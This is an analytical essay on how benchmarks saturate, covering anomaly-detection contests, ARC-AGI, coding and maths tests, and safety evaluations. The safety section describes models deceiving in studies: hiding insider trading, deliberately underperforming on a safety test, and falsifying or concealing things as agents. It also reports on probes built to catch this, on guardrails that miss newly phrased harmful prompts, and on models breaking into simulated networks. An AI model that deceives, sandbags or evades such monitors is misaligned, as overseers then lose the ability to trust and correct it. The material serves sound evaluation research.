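The list of earlier editions in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) shows that the organisers have made the test less familiar in stages. The first contest, in 2020, had no deliberate change of domain. The 2021 edition added shifted conditions, such as a different operating speed or background noise. The 2022 edition asked for domain generalisation, where one detector has to work across conditions without information about which apply. From 2023 to 2025 the task was "first-shot", with machine types in the final test that were absent from the development data.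 The 2026 edition focused on noise.

Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025) explain in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* that the first-shot rule serves a practical need, since a factory should be able to use a detector on a new type of machine without first tuning its settings for that machine. Tuning needs examples of faults, which entrants have only for the development machines, but they still receive normal recordings of the new machines to train on. Neither LivDet nor SAFE tried supplying training data from the test domain while withholding the means of tuning to it.

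New machines also make it harder to compare years, unless the organisers run an anchor system on each edition.

### Earlier drops on real videos and at a hidden hospital

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, shows how much scores can fall when the new domain is the one that matters in practice. Facebook supplied more than 100,000 clips of paid actors for training, and the best model reached about 83% accuracy on a public test set of similar clips. Facebook then tested the entries on 10,000 hidden videos, many of them ordinary footage from the internet. The winner, which had placed fourth on the public test, reached only about 65%. Some of the drop may be due to tuning to the public leaderboard rather than the new material.

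Entrants in the 2019 PhysioNet contest had to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, several hours before doctors recognise it. The organisers supplied patient records from two hospital systems, then tested the entries on other patients from those systems and on patients from a third system, whose records no entrant had seen. The best possible score was 1, and never raising an alarm scored 0. The winning entry scored about 0.43 in each of the first two systems and −0.12 in the third, where using it would have been worse than having no alarms.

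### What a new domain achieves by itself

These contests differ in too many ways for a comparison of their winning scores to mean much. Thorat ran an experiment that is easier to interpret. While choosing training data for PAN 2026, he trained the same type of tiny network on samples from five collections of human and machine-written text, then tested each version on all five. The table gives the AUC, with results on a network's own collection in bold:

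| Trained on | DACTYL | DetectRL | LLMTrace | MAGA-Bench | Personagen and Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACTYL | **0.94** | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| DetectRL | 0.70 | **0.98** | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| LLMTrace | 0.84 | 0.86 | **0.96** | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MAGA-Bench | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | **0.99** | 1.00 |
| Personagen and Stack Exchange | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | **1.00** |

Networks average 0.98 on the collection they trained on and 0.84 on the others. Scores also vary more on the others, ranging from 0.64 to 0.95 on MAGA-Bench among the four networks that hadn't trained on it. Nobody withheld any data here, so a change of domain is enough to create headroom and differences between systems. However, each system was the same network trained on a different collection, so these are differences between training sets as much as between detectors.

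Every network scored at least 0.97 in the last column, including the four that were not trained on that collection. The collection's machine-written and human texts come from separate sources, so they may differ in obvious ways that have little to do with who wrote them. An organiser who picked it as a new domain would have had another saturated test.

Organisers who supply training data know what entrants could train on, so they can measure each detector on familiar and unfamiliar material and report the difference. LivDet2025 and SAFE gave up this advantage. Condrey's fall from 0.97 to 0.69 is more informative than a score of 0.69 alone, which could mean a weak detector or a hard test. The advantage shrinks when entrants use outside data or large pretrained models, as most of these contests allow.

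None of these contests ran a second track without the training set, so their results cannot show whether withholding it, in addition to testing on other domains, would have lowered scores further. The 2025 contest on forged identity cards did have such a track, and the best result on it improved.

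## Capability benchmarks for language models

Developers chose the training data for nearly every leading language model, including the two commercial models behind the winning entry in PAN's reasoning contest, so benchmark organisers cannot withhold training data as LivDet did. Organisers can instead keep the test items hidden, write them after the models are finished, or test a new domain with a type of task for which little practice material exists. In all three cases, developers can still collect or generate similar material.

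### A survey of 60 benchmarks

The broadest evidence on which benchmark designs resist saturation comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who applied their saturation index to 60 text benchmarks. From 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers released between 2022 and 2025, they selected the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

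Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. The survey also compared benchmarks with different properties:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private test items | 56 and 4 | No detectable difference | Very few private tests |
| Answers chosen from a list or written freely | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference | None; the groups are of similar age |
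| Items built from templates or not | 14 and 46 | No significant difference | Few templated tests |
| English only or multilingual | 44 and 16 | English-only tests more often saturated | They are 16 months older on average |
| Documented faults or none | 40 and 20 | Tests with faults more often saturated | They are about 21 months older on average |
| Items by experts or by crowd workers | Several groups | Expert-made tests less saturated at similar ages | The groups differ in age |

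The first row is the most relevant to re-basing. In slides about the survey, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The survey found 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated, so four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The survey therefore does not settle whether hiding the test items helps, and it has no hypothesis about withheld training data or new domains.

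The evidence on age is mixed. The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% for those up to two years old to 54.5% for those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors in a statistical model that included all the properties at once. That model may partly fit noise, because it used at least nine predictors and only 60 benchmarks. The sample may also understate the effect of age, because it would exclude any benchmark that saturated early and disappeared from developers' reports.

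The other consistent predictor was the number of test items, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the index, whose standard error shrinks as the test grows. In the earlier example with scores of 95% and 93%, the index would fall from 0.89 to 0.33 with 100,000 items instead of 1,000. The advice to use larger tests is still reasonable because more items reveal smaller differences, but the correlation is weak evidence that large tests stay difficult for longer.

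### ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2

Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, all three of its versions were saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, maintains the series.

In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so a memorised solution to one of the public training tasks should not solve a different task.

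The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the early contests. In 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that briefly trained on each test task's examples before answering reached a best score of 53.5%. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required more steps per task. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 in version 1.

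The first contest on version 2 attracted 1,455 teams. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report a winning score of 24.0% and a fifth-place score of 6.5%. Commercial models, which could not enter, were already ahead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and 54% with outside software that made it check and revise its answers. In February 2026, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

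| Date | Best on version 1 (%) | Best on version 2 (%) | Best on version 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest | About 20 | | |
| 2024 contest | 53.5 | | |
| Late 2025 | | 24 in the contest, 54 for a commercial model | |
| February and March 2026 | | 84.6 | 0.5 |
| 9 July 2026 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| 24 July 2026 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 30.2 |
| 2 September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 17 November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

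By November, ten entries were tied at 98.5% on version 1. On version 2, the first- and fifth-ranked entries were two percentage points apart, a difference of two or three of the 120 tasks, which gives a saturation index of 0.96. The index had passed the threshold for high saturation about 17 months after release.

The organisers believe that practice on similar tasks explains part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could practise by writing new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solving them, keeping the solutions that a program can verify and training on its own reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in a test from the same family is new to the model, even though the private tasks are still secret.

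Chollet and colleagues support this with an observation from their test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, which is unsurprising because so much of it is public. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect on scores or tell whether it was deliberate, and they also credit the models with a real improvement in reasoning.

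### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded by changing the type of task. In version 3, released in March 2026, a system plays small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. The organisers published 25 games to show the format and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. This is about as close as the organisers of a language-model benchmark can come to withholding training data and changing the domain at once.

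They changed the scoring too. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the system needs a, then

level score = ( min(1.15, h/a) )²

Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for a level. If it completes only the first level at that rate, it gets 1.7% for that five-level game. The fall from 84.6% on version 2 to 0.5% on version 3 therefore reflects stricter scoring as well as unfamiliar tasks.

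Scores fell at launch but stayed close together, so the new benchmark began in what the field calls stagnation. Four leading models from different developers scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for two of their successors. The benchmark started to separate the leading models in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the organisers attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

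In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, but other models were still far behind. Treating the score as an accuracy on 55 games gives a saturation index of only 0.06 on 9 November, because the fifth-best entry had 72%. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1%, which raised the fifth-best score to 96% and the index above 0.75. The benchmark went from launch to saturation in less than eight months and separated the leading models for only about four of those months.

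The ARC-AGI-3 result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and determines what it can remember. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% with the organisers' harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI reran the test with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The organisers replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison fair.

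ARC Prize later began to report results from both setups. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only its visible notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. The games are nearly saturated with OpenAI's features but still informative with the standard harness. Across six settings for how much the model reasons, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The main results list gives GPT-6 the higher figure, so its sudden lead over the July models partly reflects the change of harness.

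Comparing raw action counts might also separate models that score near 100%, without any new games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The caps on the score hide most of this advantage, so two models near 100% could still differ a good deal in how quickly they learn a game.

Some of the progress may come from practice on similar games. The official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but the organisers cannot inspect developers' training data. A developer could have trained a system on thousands of synthetic games based on the 25 public ones. The private games have different mechanics, which should limit the benefit of such training, and the foundation regards GPT-6's result as meaningful progress in generalisation.

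### Problems that are new to every model

Some contests use problems that did not exist when the models were trained. In *konwinski prize*, Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real problems reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and its problems and solutions are public. Konwinski wanted to know how the leaderboard would look if nobody could have trained on the test.

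Teams submitted their systems to the K Prize by 12 March 2025. The organisers froze the systems and, over the next three months, collected problems that people reported after that date. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, counted 616 teams. TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reported that the winner solved 7.5% of the problems, while the best system on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, scored 75%.

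Contamination cannot explain the whole gap, because the two tests also had different entrants. The contest ran offline with limited computing power, which excluded the strongest commercial models. Its systems were also frozen months before the comparison, and the new problems may have been harder. The best score on the full SWE-bench, which is also public, was only 34%. Konwinski said he did not know whether contamination or the new selection of problems explained the difference. Running the winning system on SWE-bench Verified, or a leading SWE-bench system on the new problems, would have helped separate these causes.

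Konwinski promised another phase, but the organisers do not appear to have published a second result. The first result shows that the test was hard for small open systems in 2025, but gives little indication of how long it would have stayed hard. Concern about the original benchmark was justified, though. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which created the Verified version, called it increasingly contaminated and recommended a different test.

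In the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of contests for open models, an international team of mathematicians writes new problems for each contest and keeps them hidden, but the problems may exist before the deadline. According to Wizwand's *AIMO*, which collects results from other sources, the winner solved 29 problems in 2024 and 46 in the third contest, which ended in 2026. The third contest had 50 problems and offered a much larger prize for solving 47. A mathematics forum user noted that the top score on its leaderboard had reached 38 by 1 December 2025 (Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*).

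Because each contest has new problems, the rise from 29 to 46 cannot come from memorising earlier ones. The rise is only a rough measure of progress, since the problems may have differed in difficulty. If Wizwand's figure is right, new problems of a familiar kind now leave little room for improvement, even for models small enough to enter the contest.

Closed models can take such a test if everyone receives the problems at about the same time. GMA Network reports that at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, technology companies got the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam and had to answer within a time limit. First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems, was harder. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best model had solved six of the ten problems.

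Solving an unseen research problem doesn't necessarily mean that a model found a new idea, because known methods may be enough. Scientific American describes how the models in First Proof found obscure references and persistently tried well-known techniques. In one case, a model succeeded with an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious. Finding and applying existing methods in this way is still a useful ability.

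FrontierMath relies on secrecy instead of timing. Experts wrote its difficult mathematics problems in or before 2024, and most of them remain private. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. The top score can rise by at most six more points, but it does not show whether the leading models are tied. It could reflect better mathematical ability, heavy training on similar problems, or both.

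### How long the benchmarks stayed informative

| Benchmark | Released | What was new to the models | Best scores | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | The rule in each task | About 20% (2020), 53.5% (2024), 98.5% (2026) | More than five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The rule in each task | 54% (late 2025), 95.8% (November 2026) | About 17 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | The type of task, its rules and its goals | 0.5% (March 2026), 100% (November 2026) | Less than eight months |
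| FrontierMath | 2024 | The problems | 94% (September 2026) | Six points left after about two years |
| Konwinski Prize | First round in 2025 | Problems reported after the deadline | 7.5% (2025) | Unknown after one published round |
| AIMO | First contest in 2024 | New problems for each contest | 29 solved (2024), 46 of 50 (2026) | Four problems left in the third contest |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Nothing, since the problems are public | 75% (July 2025) | OpenAI rejected it as contaminated after 18 months |

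ARC-AGI-3 had the most thorough protection against preparation but saturated the fastest. By November 2026, all three ARC versions were saturated and FrontierMath was close to its ceiling, although the four benchmarks were released up to seven years apart. Rapid improvement in the models explains this better than the age or design of any one benchmark. A benchmark released shortly before such an improvement will saturate quickly even if it is well designed.

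How quickly a test saturates also depends on which systems take it. In late 2025, version 2 of ARC-AGI still separated contest entrants well: first place scored 24% and fifth place 6.5%. By then, a commercial model had scored above 50%. A test that is too easy for the best closed models can still be useful to people who build small open ones.

Scores on version 1 also stagnated for years, until models learned to reason at length before answering. Chollet's foundation regards this as a success because scores rose when that advance came. But the benchmark was of little use to someone choosing between two models in 2022, since both failed it.

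### The case for competitions

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up on fixed benchmarks. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that runs AI competitions. Their main concern is leakage, which includes any way a system can use information about the test that it should not have. As a rule of thumb, they treat a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

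No published benchmark can meet that standard, and a private one stops meeting it once a company uses it to test a model on the company's own servers. Sculley and colleagues therefore propose replacing reproducible tests with repeatable procedures for making new ones. A competition can test thousands of systems on the same new items at once, on machines without internet access. Nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions, but the systems can be compared directly because they were all tested together.

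One way to test models on new data is to write new problems, as AIMO does. Another is to collect the test items late, as the Konwinski Prize does. A third is to use existing items whose answers nobody yet knows. For example, 1,625 teams in a biology contest predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

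Two Kaggle contests show why a hidden test set is not enough. In one, on detecting signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings and matched their average strength to the background. But the code stored the artificial signals with less numerical precision, which left a tiny difference in the averages that was enough to identify them. In the other, a few teams found a research paper that had already described the test data.

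These cases support the argument about leakage, but they come from competitions, so competitions evidently have leaks too. Sculley and colleagues reply that a large crowd of entrants finds leaks quickly. That is plausible, but they don't compare how well competitions and fixed benchmarks predict performance elsewhere. Without that comparison, calling competitions the "gold standard" is a judgement about their procedure.

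Cost is the most obvious drawback. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio and tested about 500 people, paying each $115 per session plus $5 per completed game. Running GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. If every new model needs new items, organisers have to pay for much of the preparation again.

High costs also keep tests small. A few dozen new items can prevent memorisation, but they are too few to rank systems that are nearly equal. A score of 46 out of 50 has a standard error of about two problems, so missing AIMO's larger prize by one problem is weak evidence about a system's ability. On a ten-problem test such as First Proof, a score of six has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. By the textbook formula, reliably separating systems that score 96% and 94% takes about 900 items.

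Secure contests also tend to exclude the most capable models, because their developers will not hand over the weights. Limits on computing put contest entrants further behind those models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a contest budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, whereas the commercial system that scored 54% on version 2 spent $31 per task. The contest therefore measured what open systems could do on a small budget and left the most capable models untested.

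Organisers can admit closed models by sending every developer the items at once, as the Mathematical Olympiad did. Under Sculley and colleagues' rule, however, those items are then used up. A less drastic option is to publish part of the test and keep the rest private. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, publishes half of its items. A model that does much better on the public half than on the private half may have trained on the public items.

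None of these designs prevents developers from training on similar tasks. That matters little for the Konwinski Prize, because a model that can fix new software problems is useful even if it trained on similar ones. It matters more for ARC-AGI, because few people need coloured-grid puzzles solved for their own sake.

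## Safety benchmarks

Training on similar tasks is a bigger problem in a safety test than in a test of software repair. A model trained to refuse a known list of harmful requests may still comply with other harmful requests, and its developer most needs to know about those failures.

Saturation means different things for different types of safety test. Developers want near-perfect scores on behaviour tests, such as those that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. That score could mean that the model is safe in general, or only that its training suited prompts of this type. Even if the score carried over to real use, the model would fail on 2,200 of every million harmful requests. The models still differed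 in how often they refused harmless requests, at 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to rule out dangers. They reason that any model able to carry out a serious network attack could also solve certain simpler exercises, so a model that fails the exercises can't carry out the attack. A model that passes may be dangerous or may only be good at the exercises, so the tests can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company could no longer use its tests to rule out the next level of risk from autonomous AI research, and went ahead on the basis of a survey of its employees. The model had also saturated the company's cyber tests.

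A rule-out test can work without ranking models, but its tasks must be hard enough for safe models to fail and still easier than the dangerous activity. As models improve, fewer tasks meet both conditions.

### Guardrails on newly written prompts

Many AI services run a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails that anyone can download, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

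Part of the drop comes from the new set having only ten harmless prompts, compared with about 500 in the public set. A permissive guardrail gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on a set with few of them, even if it blocks the same share of harmful prompts. The share of harmful prompts blocked is a fairer comparison, and Young's totals give that share to within a few points. The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

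| Guardrail | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful prompts blocked, public (%) | Harmful prompts blocked, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–45 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 47–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 18–26 |
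| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but blocked about as many harmful prompts as before, so its drop is almost entirely due to the mix of prompts. The drops of the three leading guardrails are real, since they blocked 82% to 91% of the harmful public prompts but at most half of the new ones. Their ranking also reversed. On the new prompts, the larger Granite model beat Qwen3Guard by 13 points, a little over two standard errors.

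The guardrails whose scores fell least had low scores to begin with. LlamaGuard-3-1B and the smaller Granite model classified only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, an error rate that would annoy users. The smaller Granite model blocked 49.9% of all harmful prompts, allowed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on the remaining 37.6%. Among the guardrails that scored well on the public prompts, the larger Granite model's score fell least.

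The new set could not have revealed excessive blocking, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 93% on it. It is also unclear why scores fell. The guardrails could not have trained on the new prompts, but these prompts also stated their harmful purpose less openly than most of the public ones. Young suspects that some guardrails had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges he cannot prove it. Adding new prompts in the blunter style of the public ones would have helped separate the effect of keeping prompts secret from the effect of an unfamiliar domain.

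*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guardrails across eight domains and finds that each does well in some and poorly in others. Within a domain, such as social media, guardrails that do well on one type of content usually do well on the rest. An organiser could therefore learn more by adding a new domain than by adding prompts to an old one.

### Lie detectors

Some researchers try to detect lying from a model's internal workings. The usual tool is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe turns one such list, a, into a score:

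score = w · a + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, then choose the score above which the probe flags an answer as deceptive. A probe trained on one type of lie is useful only if it also detects other types, since nobody has examples of every lie a model might tell.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, trained probes on simple material, such as answers a model gave when told to be honest or to deceive. It tested them on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The probes distinguished deceptive from honest answers with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. Apollo still judged this insufficient for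 a robust defence.

Liars' Bench, a later collection, gave a less favourable picture of existing lie detectors. It contains about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The detectors consistently missed some types of lie, and did especially badly when a reader could not tell from the transcript alone that the model was lying. An outsider can check a model's claim about a public fact, for example, but a false statement about the model's own knowledge is much harder to expose.

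*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tests probes on records of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) under pressure to deceive. The probe for outright falsification had an AUC of 0.979, which looks close to saturated. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. When the target also included concealment and evasive answers, the AUC fell to 0.943 and the detection rate at the 2% threshold fell to 35.9%.

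As in the RAID contest on machine-written text, a stricter limit on false alarms would create headroom without new data. Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn may be too high for long tasks. Over 50 turns, an honest agent would have a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming turns are independent.

The *AgentDecept* results are weaker evidence about probes that can read the deceiving model itself. Google's Gemini produced the test runs, but the probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of those runs. The probes could therefore use only what GLM could infer from the text, whereas Apollo's probe read the activations of the deceiving model.

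### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, tries to limit tuning to its AILuminate benchmark by hiding the test prompts. The benchmark measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime. Developers can use 12,000 practice prompts, but MLCommons keeps the 12,000 prompts in the official test secret. A written standard defines which answers count as violations (*AILuminate*, 2025). A group of specialised language models judges the answers, and people rate a small share to check the automated verdicts.

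The grade depends mostly on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons based on relatively safe open-weight models:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |

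Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts. A chatbot with a rate of 0.9% is then graded "very good", and one with 1.1% is only "good". To be graded "excellent", a chatbot must give fewer than 12 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. At such low rates, the automated judges must be very accurate. If they wrongly marked one harmless answer in 500 as a violation, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a rate of 0.2% and miss the top grade.

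MLCommons could also make the relative grades stricter without writing new prompts, by choosing a safer reference system. The same chatbot could then drop from "very good" to "good" even though its answers had not changed. The threshold for the top grade is fixed, so it would not move.

A much better result on the practice prompts than on the official ones would suggest tuning, as it would with the public and private halves of FACTS Grounding. A small difference would be only weak evidence of safety, because the official prompts, though hidden, are of a familiar kind. Young's results suggest that harmful requests in a less familiar form can be much harder to catch.

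### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly had to replace its tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. These tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into or take over.

The Last Ones, an early cyber range, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring system that groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached. Partial credit made the range informative before any model could finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten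 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the most capable models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range. The range was still useful for testing weaker models, and showed that open-weight models were about seven months behind.

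AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, which it kept informative by limiting how much text a model could process. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets the limit at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Even so, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the models could handle. The limit keeps scores comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. This is a serious drawback when the purpose is to rule out a danger, because an attacker could let a model process more text.

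For a harder test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

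| Range | Main difficulty | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Long attack on a weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
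| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but only cost, not success rate, separated the successors from each other. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A range that every leading model solves can therefore still show how cheap an attack has become, which helps in judging how many people could afford one.

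The results are also harder to interpret because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models still had no login details. They are therefore better evidence of what a model can do after a network's outer defences have failed than of whether it can get through them. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

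### Cyber tests with room left

Nearly saturated benchmarks can understate a new model's progress. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the scores were similar because some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of the benchmarks were close to their ceilings. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap in the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Combining about 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

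ExploitBench soon stopped being informative. SecurityWeek reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on it. OpenAI also tested the model on more recently disclosed flaws. During those tests, it found two previously unknown flaws by itself.

FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, has more room because it includes several levels of difficulty and asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. There is no published solution to memorise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

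| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the levels do not rise steadily in difficulty. The test still separated the two models, and the top level remains unsolved, which leaves room to measure progress in later models. Zero Energy had a single objective, so success rates jumped from 0% to 100% between two generations of models.

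### Models that recognise a test

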